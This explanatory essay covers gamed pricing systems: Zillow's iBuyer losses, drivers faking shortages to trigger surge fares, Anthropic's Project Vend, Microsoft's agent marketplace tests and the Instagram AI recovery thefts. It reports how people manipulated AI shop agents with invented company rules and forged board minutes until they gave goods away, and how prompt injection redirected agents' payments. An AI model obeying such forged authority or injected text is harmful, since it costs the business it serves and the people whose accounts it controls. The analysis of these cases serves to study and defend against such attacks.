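Buchak and colleagues looked for signs of adverse selection in property records from 2013 to 2018 for Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County in Georgia. They first fitted a simple statistical model to predict prices from the date and the recorded features and location of the house. It explained over 80% of the variation in prices when an iBuyer was involved and 68% in other sales. The prices other buyers pay seem to reflect things that are hard to record in a database, such as the view or a badly kept house next door. The owner also knows about these things and can use them to judge whether an iBuyer's offer is generous.

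If that knowledge hurts iBuyers, they should avoid houses that are hard to value, and they did. Even in cities where they operated, they bought none of the hardest-to-price quarter of houses, and their returns were lowest on the difficult houses they did buy. They also paid 3.6% less than other buyers for comparable houses, which suggests that the average seller gave up about $9,000 for speed. The true figure would be lower if the houses had faults that the records missed, because part of the discount would then reflect their worse condition.

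Inspecting each house thoroughly would reduce the errors, but the delay would remove the reason to sell to an iBuyer. In the economists' simulation of the housing market, a slow buyer with perfect information had almost no customers. When an iBuyer was fast but could no longer tell good houses from bad ones, its market share fell from about 5% to just above 1%.

The simulation also covered a very hot market, in which listed houses sold in about 30 days and an iBuyer still needed 15. Owners of good houses then had little reason to accept a discount. The iBuyer's market share fell almost to zero, and about 80% of the purchases its model had rated good were poor. The market was similarly hot in 2021. According to Zillow's data, the typical listing found a buyer in under 30 days in 67% of US metropolitan areas that June, compared with 5% a year earlier. The researchers concluded that iBuyers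 should have bought fewer houses in 2021.

That conclusion comes from a July 2022 revision, after Zillow had closed the business, so it is an explanation in hindsight. But the 2020 version already included the general warning about fast pricing and adverse selection.

### The market, the sellers or the managers

Barton blamed unpredictable prices, but the housing market had not crashed. Buchak and colleagues pointed out that prices were rising in most areas during 2021, so a company that simply held houses should have gained. GeekWire reported that Zillow's write-downs for the second half of the year came to $405 million, well below the $544 million to $569 million that its November announcement implied. In February 2022, Barton told investors that the houses were selling faster and at better prices than projected, according to RISMedia (2022).

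A milder version of the explanation is more plausible. A company that bases its offers on a 10% rise in prices loses money if they rise by only 4%. A model fitted to recent sales during a boom can easily overestimate how long the boom will last. This would be concept drift, because the same house no longer gains value at the rate the model learned. The error would also take months to show up. Zillow had not yet resold most of the houses it bought that summer, so it could not check its estimates against resale prices for its newest and most numerous purchases.

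Adverse selection would have made any forecasting error more expensive, because the owners most willing to sell were those whose houses Zillow had overvalued. The evidence of this is strong for iBuyers in general but indirect for Zillow in 2021, because the property records Buchak and colleagues studied ended in 2018.

Managers may also have raised offers above the model's price to buy more houses. Their plans included $20 billion in annual revenue from the business, according to GeekWire. The annual report listed the number of houses sold as a key metric because it indicated how many customers were adopting the service. This number is a poor measure of success, since a company can always find more sellers by paying too much. In the example with owners who are in no hurry, dropping the $15,000 margin doubles the number of purchases and quadruples the total loss.

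Zillow wrote in its annual report that it had "unintentionally" bought houses at too high a price. That would be hard to reconcile with a deliberate decision to pay more than the model recommended, but Zillow could still have chosen to keep expanding while the forecasts were uncertain. Buchak and colleagues observed that Zillow expanded more aggressively than its rivals, but declined to speculate about why.

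Zillow could use its internal records to distinguish between these explanations. If managers raised the offers, the prices paid would exceed the model's recommendations. If market forecasts were too optimistic, the model would have overestimated the value of houses whose owners refused as well as those Zillow bought. Adverse selection would produce larger overestimates for the houses Zillow bought than for the others. Comparing the two groups is easier than comparing blocked and approved card payments, because many owners who refuse an offer later sell to someone else at a publicly recorded price.

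### Opendoor and the rivals that bought less

Zillow's competitors faced the same housing market, but Buchak and colleagues reported that other iBuyers appeared to cut their purchases in late 2021, as the simulation recommends. Opendoor stayed in business after Zillow closed its home-buying operation. The comparison supports the view that Zillow's decision to keep buying mattered at least as much as the state of the market.

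Opendoor had not necessarily solved the pricing problem. In a Columbia Business School article written in or after June 2025, Tomasz Piskorski, who co-wrote the iBuyer study, noted that Opendoor had persistently lost money, generally between 5% and 15% of revenue. Redfin closed its home-buying programme in 2022. Buying fewer homes can limit the losses from adverse selection, but it also leaves fewer sales to cover fixed costs.

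Piskorski also said that a valuation error of just above 5% of a house's value can be enough to attract owners of overpriced or problematic properties and make an iBuyer's market share collapse. The 5% comes from the research team's simulation, so it indicates scale rather than a precise limit, but the Zestimate's typical error for unlisted houses was higher, at over 7%. Better models would help only up to a point. Even with perfect technology, iBuyers in the simulation handled no more than 20% of sales, partly because their houses stand empty while they wait for a buyer.

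### The log-offs at Reagan National

Ride-hailing companies also set prices by computer, but their models respond within minutes to what drivers and passengers are doing. When passengers outnumber available drivers, Uber and Lyft raise the fare, which is called surge pricing. The higher fare leads some passengers to wait and draws drivers to the area. It also keeps enough drivers free that they don't spend most of their time driving to distant passengers.

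In May 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport had found a way to trigger surge prices (*Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*). According to the report, between 120 and 150 drivers would gather in a car park to wait for the evening rush. Several times a night they all switched off their apps for a minute or two, so the system recorded a shortage of drivers. Once the fare had risen, they switched the apps back on and took the more expensive trips. One driver told the station that they knew when the planes landed and logged off five minutes before (Youn 2019, *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*).

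The number of logged-in drivers is normally a good proxy for the number willing to work. At the airport, drivers who were willing to work logged off while they waited, so the proxy was no longer accurate. Strategic classification usually treats each person's response separately, but this trick requires drivers to cooperate. If ten drivers stay logged in, the shortage looks less severe and those ten get the first passengers, so each driver has some reason to defect. Waiting in one place presumably helped the drivers cooperate, because they could see who was taking part.

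The drivers were unhappy with their pay, and one claimed that Uber kept 35% to 40% of what passengers paid. The log-offs somewhat resembled a small strike, except that these drivers intended to work that evening anyway. Drivers who really refuse to work for the ordinary fare give the company true information about what it needs to pay. These drivers made supply look lower than it was for two minutes, and passengers who had just landed paid higher fares as a result.

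Lyft said that drivers who tampered with prices could lose access to the app. Uber said the practice was not widespread and that it had safeguards, according to Complex's *Uber and Lyft Drivers Are Reportedly Tricking the App to Charge Riders*, which added that WJLA had since reported similar behaviour in other cities. Youn and Complex both rely on WJLA, so their accounts are not independent confirmation, and neither establishes how much extra passengers paid. The companies could work that out from their own logs, since it is easy to spot a hundred phones in one car park that disconnect in the same minute and return shortly afterwards.

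A company could guard against the trick by counting drivers who were logged in nearby a few minutes ago as still available, but it would then react more slowly when drivers really had gone home.

### Multiplying the fare or adding a fixed sum

A single driver can also game surge prices by turning down some trips and waiting for better ones. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019), in *Driver Surge Pricing*, studied how the formula for drivers' pay affects this. Their research informed a change to the formula at Uber, where Nazerzadeh worked. Uber had multiplied normal pay during a surge, for example by 1.6. It switched to adding a fixed sum, such as $7.80, with an adjustment for very long trips.

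The surge in force when a trip starts determines the pay for the whole trip. Suppose a driver normally earns $0.50 a minute and expects the current surge to end very soon. The figures below are invented and assume that the driver finds work at the normal rate as soon as a short trip ends.

| Pay over the next 40 minutes | 10-minute trip, then 30 minutes of ordinary work | 40-minute trip |
|---|---|---|
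| Surge doubles the pay | $10 + $15 = $25 | $40 |
| Surge adds $12.50 | $17.50 + $15 = $32.50 | $32.50 |

If the surge doubles the pay, it adds $5 to the short trip and $20 to the long one, so a driver who is offered the short trip may prefer to refuse it and wait. A fixed surge of $12.50 adds the same amount to both, which removes that reason to refuse. If short and long trips are equally common, the company spends no more than before, because $12.50 is the average of $5 and $20.

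Garg and Nazerzadeh proved a more general result for a driver who knows the length of each trip, can refuse trips without penalty, and wants to maximise long-run hourly earnings. They call a pay formula incentive compatible if such a driver earns the most by accepting every trip. Paying in proportion to trip length is incentive compatible when conditions never change, because every minute with a passenger pays the same. It may not be when surges come and go at random, because the driver may earn more by refusing short trips during a surge and refusing long trips at ordinary times to be free when the next surge begins.

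They also derived a formula that removes the incentive to refuse trips during a surge. For a trip of length t, the driver receives

pay = m × t + z × q(t),

where m is a rate per minute, z sets the size of the supplement, and q(t) is the probability that conditions are back to normal when the trip ends. With the paper's illustrative rates, read as hourly, a surge lasts 15 minutes on average and the ordinary periods between surges last an hour. Then q is about 0.45 for a 10-minute trip, 0.65 for 20 minutes and 0.80 for an hour. Because it levels off, the supplement is nearly the same for all longer trips, and a fixed sum is a reasonable approximation that drivers can easily read on a map. It overpays very short trips somewhat.

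Multiplying the fare works better than adding a fixed sum when a surge lasts all evening. With a fixed sum, a driver can complete four 10-minute trips in the time of one 40-minute trip and collect the $12.50 four times, so drivers have a reason to refuse long trips. And if surges pay far more than ordinary work, drivers will refuse long ordinary trips rather than risk missing the next surge, whatever formula sets the pay for ordinary trips.

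Garg and Nazerzadeh tested the theory on 503,383 trips from early 2017 by drivers for RideAustin, a non-profit service in Texas whose surge pricing multiplied fares. They compared what each driver who accepted a trip earned over the next 90 minutes with the earnings of another driver who was free nearby. As the surge multiplier rose, long trips became more valuable but short ones did not, and at high multipliers drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short trip. When the researchers recalculated the same trips with a fixed supplement instead of a multiplier, short trips during strong surges became worth about $15 an hour more. This was a simulation that assumed drivers would behave as they had before.

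The formula matters more when drivers know more about a trip before accepting it. At the time of the study, many could not see a trip's length until they picked up the passenger, although some phoned ahead to ask or cancelled on arrival. In a statement to WUSA9 about a drivers' strike at Reagan National, Uber said drivers could see their pay and destination before accepting a trip. This is fairer to drivers, but it also lets them refuse unprofitable trips immediately. A fixed supplement gives them less reason to refuse. It would not prevent the joint log-offs, because a false shortage raises drivers' pay under either formula.

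## Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and customers who bargain

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called the experiment Project Vend and nicknamed the shopkeeper Claudius. Unlike the drivers at Reagan National, who had to act together to change a price set by a formula, Claudius's customers could often change a price just by asking.

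### What Claudius could decide

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's June 2025 report, quotes part of the instructions, which told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, that it had to make a profit from popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could search the web, keep notes, email a wholesaler, ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves, talk to customers on Slack, and change prices at the checkout. It chose what to sell, what to charge and when to reorder.

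The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for help with harmful substances, but it was much easier to persuade on price. Employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, which others used to reduce prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee's light-hearted request for a tungsten cube had set off a run of orders for metal objects, and Claudius quoted prices for these without checking what they cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large purchase of cubes, which Claudius then sold for less than it had paid.

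Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. With 25% off, an item bought for $3 and listed at $4 would earn nothing.

Claudius also missed chances to charge more. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand just once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

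### Price checks, procedures and a supervisor

The shop lost money in this first phase. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a second phase with better results. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, ran the shop, which expanded to New York and London. By the later months, few weeks had a negative profit margin. Anthropic presented the results in charts and gave no total profit or loss in dollars for either phase.

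Anthropic counted fixed procedures among the most effective changes. Before quoting a price or delivery time for a new product, Claudius now had to check both with its research tools, which raised prices and lengthened waits. Its inventory system always showed what the shop had paid for each item, and payment links let it collect payment before placing an order.

A supervising agent named Seymour Cash was less successful. It set sales targets, required its own approval for financial decisions, and banned prices below a 50% margin. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds, and doubled the number of store credits. Someone who tracked only discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved, even though refunds and credits gave up the full price of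 an item. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic suggested that the business may have started to make money despite Seymour.

It's hard to know how much each change helped, because Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and supervision in overlapping steps. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals, which would have improved the results even without the new tools.

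The improved shop could still be fooled. Claudius accepted one employee's unsupported claim that his whole department had voted on a name for the supervisor, and then announced that a staff member was the new chief executive. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until another employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such deals.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

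In mid-November 2025 Anthropic let outsiders try both versions. Joanna Stern described the three-week trial in a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. Claudius started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

The first version of Claudius, again running on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few people were using the channel. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. After one of them spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, it declared a day on which everything was free. Another invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5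 "for marketing purposes" and gave it away. By then it had lost more than $1,000. The newsroom later returned the console, which may be why Slashdot's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars.

The second version, which ran on Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour in charge, refused price cuts for a while. The reporter who had invented the Soviet machine then produced a document about the company's legal status, along with minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

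### Why one concession leads to the next

Anthropic suspected that many of these problems came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. For the newsroom trial, Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that long conversations may have filled the model's context until it no longer kept to its goals and rules. Both explanations could be true. A full context would explain why Claudius stopped following its instructions, but not why its mistakes consistently favoured customers. Helpfulness training might explain that, but so might the requests Claudius received, since nearly everyone who wrote to it was asking for something and customers rarely ask a shop to raise its prices.

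Discounts are harder to refuse when customers ask for them in small steps. Suppose an item costs the shop $14 and sells for $20. A customer gets 10% off for buying two, another 10% because a colleague paid less, and two more 10% discounts for similarly reasonable causes. The price falls to $18, $16.20, $14.58 and finally $13.12. The last discount is the smallest in dollars, but it takes the price below cost. If a model compares each request only with the previous price, that discount will look no different from the others.

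Customers also learn from each other. Suppose a model refuses 98% of improper requests and 70 people each try once (these figures are also invented). If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or about 76%. Anyone who succeeds can then tell the others what to write. Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *The price isn't right* reported a real case. When the fashion company Oh Polly introduced a chatbot that negotiates prices, a shopper's video about it drew over 41,000 views, and one commenter claimed to have just got a £150 dress for £98.

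The forged board minutes and the invented company rule were gaming because they gave Claudius false information. Haggling is not gaming if the customer means what they say, and the same is true of a driver who refuses to drive for the ordinary fare.

A minimum price enforced by checkout software doesn't depend on what customers tell the model. If the software rejects every price below cost plus 20%, a story about the Soviet Union can't get a customer a lower one. Seymour's ban on low margins and the forged minutes were both text for a model to interpret. The rule has to be in software that the model cannot change. A shop can still let a model bargain above the minimum if it is willing to sell to everyone at that price, since all customers may learn how to get it.

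Rejecting an unauthorised discount at the checkout does not settle every dispute. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, by Hinojosa, discusses a single, unverified Reddit post about a small British shop whose chatbot invented an 80% discount after an hour of persuasion. The owner cancelled the order, worth more than £8,000, even though the checkout had rejected the discount code. Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally be bound by what their chatbots promise, because customers cannot tell which promises the business has authorised. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages after its chatbot misinformed a customer about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. That customer had relied on the chatbot's answer in good faith, which makes his claim much stronger than that of someone who pressed a chatbot until it offered a discount.

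### Microsoft's simulated market

Project Vend had no control group. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested agents under controlled conditions, but most of its measurements concern buyers. Agents acting for customers searched for businesses, talked to the businesses' agents, and paid for an order. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses (Mexican restaurants and building contractors). Each market had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

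A customer agent's score was the value of its order minus the price. An order that included every requested item and amenity was worth twice the items' average price, and any other order was worth nothing. If a meal costs $10 on average, an agent that finds the right one for $9 scores 11, and an agent that pays $9 for the wrong one scores −9. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total when the system gave them the three best matches.

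The researchers then compared honest business descriptions with ones that used one of five manipulative tactics: fake awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, and two strengths of prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most, but under the stronger injection the manipulative restaurant received an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments. Prompt injection often redirected every payment by GPT-4o and two small open models, and fake awards and reviews also worked on the small models.

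Sonnet 4.5 ran the second newsroom version, which accepted forged minutes. The two results are compatible because a fake award in a restaurant's description is one short piece of advertising, while the reporters could watch how Claudius responded and try something else.

All the models favored the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, but in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, it was only 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%). Taking the first of several equally good offers doesn't hurt the customer, so these percentages don't measure harm. But when agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspected that their agents contacted more unsuitable businesses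 and then accepted an early, poor offer.

Later researchers have sought to rule out this tendency before measuring anything else. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, requires that the order of the options not determine a model's choice. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measured how much extra an agent would pay because of a marketing phrase, also found a strong bias towards the first option.

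### Training an agent to bargain

Sellers can make the same mistake. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a model was selling a baby product that had cost it $18.75. A buyer offered $19, describing this as below the seller's minimum. The model accepted because the offer exceeded its cost. The 25-cent profit was better than nothing, but the model never approached another buyer who had a budget of $40.11.

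Training AI agents on the results of negotiations appears to make them less likely to give in to a sympathetic story. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buying agents against a simulated seller who begged for a quick sale. The trained agent scored 0.70 on a measure of how good a deal it got, compared with 0.38 for the best commercial model. Training also cut how often the agent went over its budget, from 7.8% of cases to 0.2%. This supports Anthropic's idea that rewarding sound business decisions would help.

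Firm instructions may matter less. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees bought and sold the employees' own belongings, agreeing on 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the prices it got, but the choice of model did. In parallel runs of the market, where the median price was $12, Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less when buying. People with the weaker model rated their deals as equally fair. These results are consistent with the success of the procedures in Project Vend, which gave Claudius information about costs instead of telling it to be tough.

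The forms of pressure that work also vary from test to test. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) had 17 models bargain on behalf of users. Appeals to authority and urgency barely increased breaches, such as revealing a passport number, but very low offers worsened the agents' results by 7 percentage points and refusals to budge worsened them by 9.

### How much an office shop can show

Project Vend and the newsroom trial show that persuasion can empty an AI-run shop, but not how often it would. The customers were colleagues who treated breaking the system as a game, and Anthropic told Stern that the newsroom model had fewer guardrails than those it offers to Claude users. On the other hand, everyone could see who was asking, and customers had little to gain beyond snacks and a games console. A commercial shop would have many customers who never bargain, and perhaps a few anonymous ones who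 make a living from it.

Andon Labs has since put an agent called Luna in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. The shop opened on 1 April 2026 with a budget of $100,000 and lost $13,000 in its first weeks, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. After five months, just over $60,000 was left, and revenue of about $20,000 roughly equalled the bill for the AI model, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported. It also reported that, unlike Claudius, Luna set prices too high, charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. Luna was lenient with its staff rather than its customers, and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, said that more ruthless models had made more money in tests.

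The best evidence from ordinary shoppers comes from *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a randomised trial of sales agents. An agent trained on commercial conversations made no unauthorised offers, while a general-purpose model made three. That difference could be chance if they handled similar numbers of customers. Complaints were no more common with the trained agent than with no agent. Few of these shoppers are likely to have spent an hour arguing with a sales agent, so the trial is better evidence about everyday mistakes than about how agents handle determined hagglers.

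## Instagram's AI account recovery and the measures used for support bots

A support bot with power over accounts can harm someone who isn't in the conversation, whereas the shop itself bore the loss when Claudius gave away a tungsten cube. For about six weeks in the spring of 2026, thieves used Meta's AI-assisted recovery tool to get into other people's Instagram accounts. A manager who counted completed recoveries would have had trouble telling these thefts from ordinary successes.

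### What Meta reported to the states

People locked out of Instagram could ask Meta's AI account recovery tool for help and have it send a password reset link to their email address. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, calls the tool High Touch Support, or HTS. US states require companies to report many data breaches to the state's attorney general.

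A reset link lets whoever opens it choose a new password. This is reasonably safe if the link goes only to an address already on file, because the requester then needs access to the owner's email. The software should have compared the address a person gave with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed. Because of a bug, it sent the link to the address given even when the two differed, so a requester could choose a new password without access to the owner's email.

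Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, described an attackers' video in which the bot added a new address to the account and then sent a one-time code there. In its letter, Meta mentions a link rather than a code and doesn't mention any change to the account's details. The weakness is the same in both versions, because a code or link sent to a stranger's address can confirm that the stranger controls that address but not that they own the account.

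The attackers also appear to have disguised their location to match the account owner's. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026) linked this to Meta's earlier statement that its systems had become better at recognising familiar locations. Location is a proxy for ownership that is easy to fake.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), a letter to users, gives the same period. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reported that people on Telegram had discussed the flaw since March. They may have discussed it before anyone used it, or Meta may have been unable to trace the earliest thefts. Word of the flaw spread through several Telegram channels on 31 May, and this may have alerted Meta, although its letter doesn't explain how it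 found out.

Meta disabled the tool that day, cancelled unused links and made every potentially affected account pass a security check. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that more users lost access after a spokesperson had said the problem was fixed, and that Telegram members claimed the method still worked. These reports don't establish that the thefts continued, because people selling stolen accounts have a reason to claim the method works, and Meta's new security check would also have locked some rightful owners out for a while.

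### How many accounts, and where

Meta told Maine that the incident affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. In its Nebraska letter, Meta said it had counted 37 people there whose passwords were reset through the tool, who did not use two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta called the number an upper bound because some of those who logged in may have been the owners. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI*, published by this week in security, nevertheless gave the total as a minimum, "at least 20,225".

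The New York Times article *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal documents showing that the incident affected about 34,000 accounts. Intruders breached 20,000 of these and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. A changed username is a strong sign of theft, since short names can sell for thousands of dollars. The number of real takeovers therefore probably lies between 3,500 and 20,225. The company holds all the logs, so it should be able to narrow this range.

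Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, so a new password alone isn't enough. This protection may explain why about 14,000 affected accounts weren't breached, although Isaac and Tan don't say why. Engadget repeated early claims that the method also worked on accounts with two-factor authentication. Meta denied this, and so did the hackers who released the video, according to Krebs on Security. The hackers' denial is credible because they had no obvious reason to understate what they could do.

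The filings don't specify whether the 20,225 people all live in the United States. Maine's form has a field for the total number of people affected, "including residents", but doesn't name a country. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats them all as Americans without giving evidence.

The total number of victims is probably a worldwide figure, though Meta hasn't confirmed this. Maine and Nebraska have about 1% of the US population between them, and they had 67 of the victims. At the same rate, the whole country would have had about 6,700, or a third of the total. Either most of the victims live abroad, or the thieves hit these two states much less than the rest of the country. The second is possible because the thieves wanted famous accounts and short usernames, whose owners may be concentrated in places like California and New York.

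The harm to each victim is also uncertain. An intruder could read private messages, birth dates and contact details, and could sometimes enter linked Facebook and Threads accounts. Meta told the states it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had looked at. In the best-known example, someone defaced the Obama White House account, unused since 2017, with political messages, but The Next Web reported that Meta denied the intruder had got in this way.

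### High Touch Support and the March assistant

Most news reports, including Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached Through Its AI Support*, identified the tool as the Meta AI support assistant, which Meta had launched in March. Meta's letters never use that name, and the March announcement never mentions High Touch Support.

The announcement is ambiguous about Instagram. Meta (2026) wrote that the assistant could reset passwords and carry out some other requests within Facebook, and would do so on Instagram "in the future". But it also said that the assistant had begun to help people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. This second function closely matches the description of HTS. Screenshots of the attacks also show people talking to the Meta AI support assistant.

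HTS was most likely either the recovery system behind the assistant's chat window or the part of the assistant that dealt with locked-out users. The internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw use a third name, "IG Forgot Password Chat". According to the documents, Meta paused only that experiment and left all its products on. That fits the letter's statement that Meta disabled the tool, if the tool was only one of several routes to the assistant. A reader of the letter might well have assumed that Meta had switched off more.

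### A missing check or a gullible bot

In its letter, Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". A spokesperson told Gizmodo that some back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". Most press coverage blamed the bot. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* was the first report, and Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness* described attackers who talked a chatbot into giving them access. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to trickery.

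These explanations call for different repairs. If the model decided who owned an account and the attackers manipulated it, Meta needs a model that is harder to manipulate or one that can't make that decision. If the model only passed on a request and other software failed to compare two addresses, a model that was harder to manipulate would at best have been a second safeguard. In that case, an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have been just as easy to abuse.

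The known details of the attack fit Meta's account better. The message in the video that 404 Media described was a short, polite request. The attacker didn't need the forged minutes or 140 messages that the Wall Street Journal's reporters used on Claudius. If a plain request was enough, the model probably had no instruction or information that would have led it to refuse, so it would be wrong to say that the attacker persuaded it.

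Meta is still responsible for the design. The tool "functioned as intended" only if the identity check counts as part of some other system. A locked-out user dealt with a single service, which accepted a request and sent a link. Meta could have found the bug before launch by asking the tool to send a link to an address that wasn't on the account. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) pointed out that Meta had promised in March to test its new AI systems rigorously. Meta has not explained which tests it ran on this tool.

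The Next Web argued that a human agent would have verified the requester's identity first. That may be true, but thieves have long deceived support staff too, and an agent whose software accepted any address might also have sent the link. Human staff would have worked more slowly, though, and might have become suspicious after several similar requests.

Meta could use its logs to determine whether persuasion played a part in the thefts. If the model sometimes refused a request to use an unknown address and then complied after an argument, it did. If the model passed on every such request, the missing check explains the thefts. The remedy is much the same in either case. The program that sends the link should compare the addresses itself and refuse if they differ, whatever the model concluded, just as a shop's checkout software can enforce a minimum price. Meta said it would repair this check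 before relaunching the tool and that it was reviewing similar recovery procedures on its other platforms.

### Why a success rate counts thieves

The obvious measure of account recovery is its success rate, the share of attempts that end with the requester getting into the account. Recovery should let owners back in and keep everyone else out, but a thief who gets in also counts as a success.

Suppose that 10,000 owners a day ask for help and 92% succeed. Then 450 thieves a day begin exploiting a flaw, and all of them succeed. The 10,000 and 92% are invented, while 450 is roughly Meta's reported total divided by the 45 days from 17 April to 31 May.

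| Invented example, one day | Owners who get in | Thieves who get in | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thieves | 9,200 of 10,000 | None | 92.0% |
| Thieves arrive, check missing | 9,200 of 10,000 | 450 of 450 | 92.3% |
| Thieves arrive, check restored | 9,200 of 10,000 | 0 of 450 | 88.0% |

The thefts raise the rate slightly, because the thieves succeed more often than the owners do. Nobody would investigate a rise of 0.3 points, which would probably look like an improvement. Restoring the check lowers the rate by more than 4 points, although every owner fares exactly as before. The version with the security hole would therefore easily win an A/B test judged on this rate.

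The company can record two recoveries for one theft, the thief's and then the owner's. The owner finds the password changed, asks for help and gets the account back, which only restores what they had. If all 450 victims ask for help and 92% of them get their accounts back, the rate stays at 92.3%.

Precision, here the share of successful recoveries that went to the real owner, would show the problem if the company could measure it. In the second row it is 9,200 out of 9,650, or 95.3%, so about one recovered account in 21 has gone to a thief. But to calculate this, the company needs to know who each requester really was. That is hard to establish, as Meta's upper bound shows. Even after an investigation, Meta could not separate all the thieves from the owners who had used the same tool.

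Some useful signs come sooner, such as how often a second person claims an account within a month of its recovery, or how often the username changes within a day. These counts miss people who have not opened Instagram for years and may never complain. A simpler measure is the number of reset links sent to addresses that were not on file, which a company can count without knowing who made the request. Under the rule in Meta's letter, that number should always have been zero.

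Judging the bot by its success rate also creates pressure to loosen its checks. In the example, some of the 800 owners who fail each day have lost access to their old email, perhaps because they changed jobs. Accepting new addresses would help them and raise the rate, but it would also help thieves. Asking for other evidence first, such as the optional selfie video that Meta introduced in 2025, reduces this risk but takes more effort and will turn some owners away. Meta called the failure a bug, and nothing suggests that it dropped the check deliberately to improve a metric.

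### Meta's 30% improvement

In December 2025, Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* reported that the "relative success rate" of hacked account recovery had risen by more than 30% that year in the United States and Canada. It did not define the rate or give its starting level. If "relative" means a proportional increase, a rise of about that size could be from 30% to 39% or from 70% to 91%, so the figure does not show how likely a person is to get an account back.

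The thefts cannot have inflated this figure, because Meta published it more than four months before the first date in its filings. It is also weak evidence about the chat assistant, which Meta was still testing at the time, starting on Facebook. The same post described other changes to recovery that could have contributed, including better alerts, recognition of familiar devices and the selfie videos.

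After the breach, Meta cited the improvement again. According to Isaac and Tan, the company credited its AI agents with a 30% increase in the number of users who recovered hacked accounts. That number can rise even if the recovery rate doesn't. If hackers take over twice as many accounts and the same share of owners recover them, the number of recoveries doubles. Meta had also reported a fall of more than 30% in new account hacks worldwide, which would tend to reduce the number of recoveries. Without the underlying figures, an outsider can't tell whether the 30% increase was in the number of recoveries or the rate, or how much of it to credit to AI.

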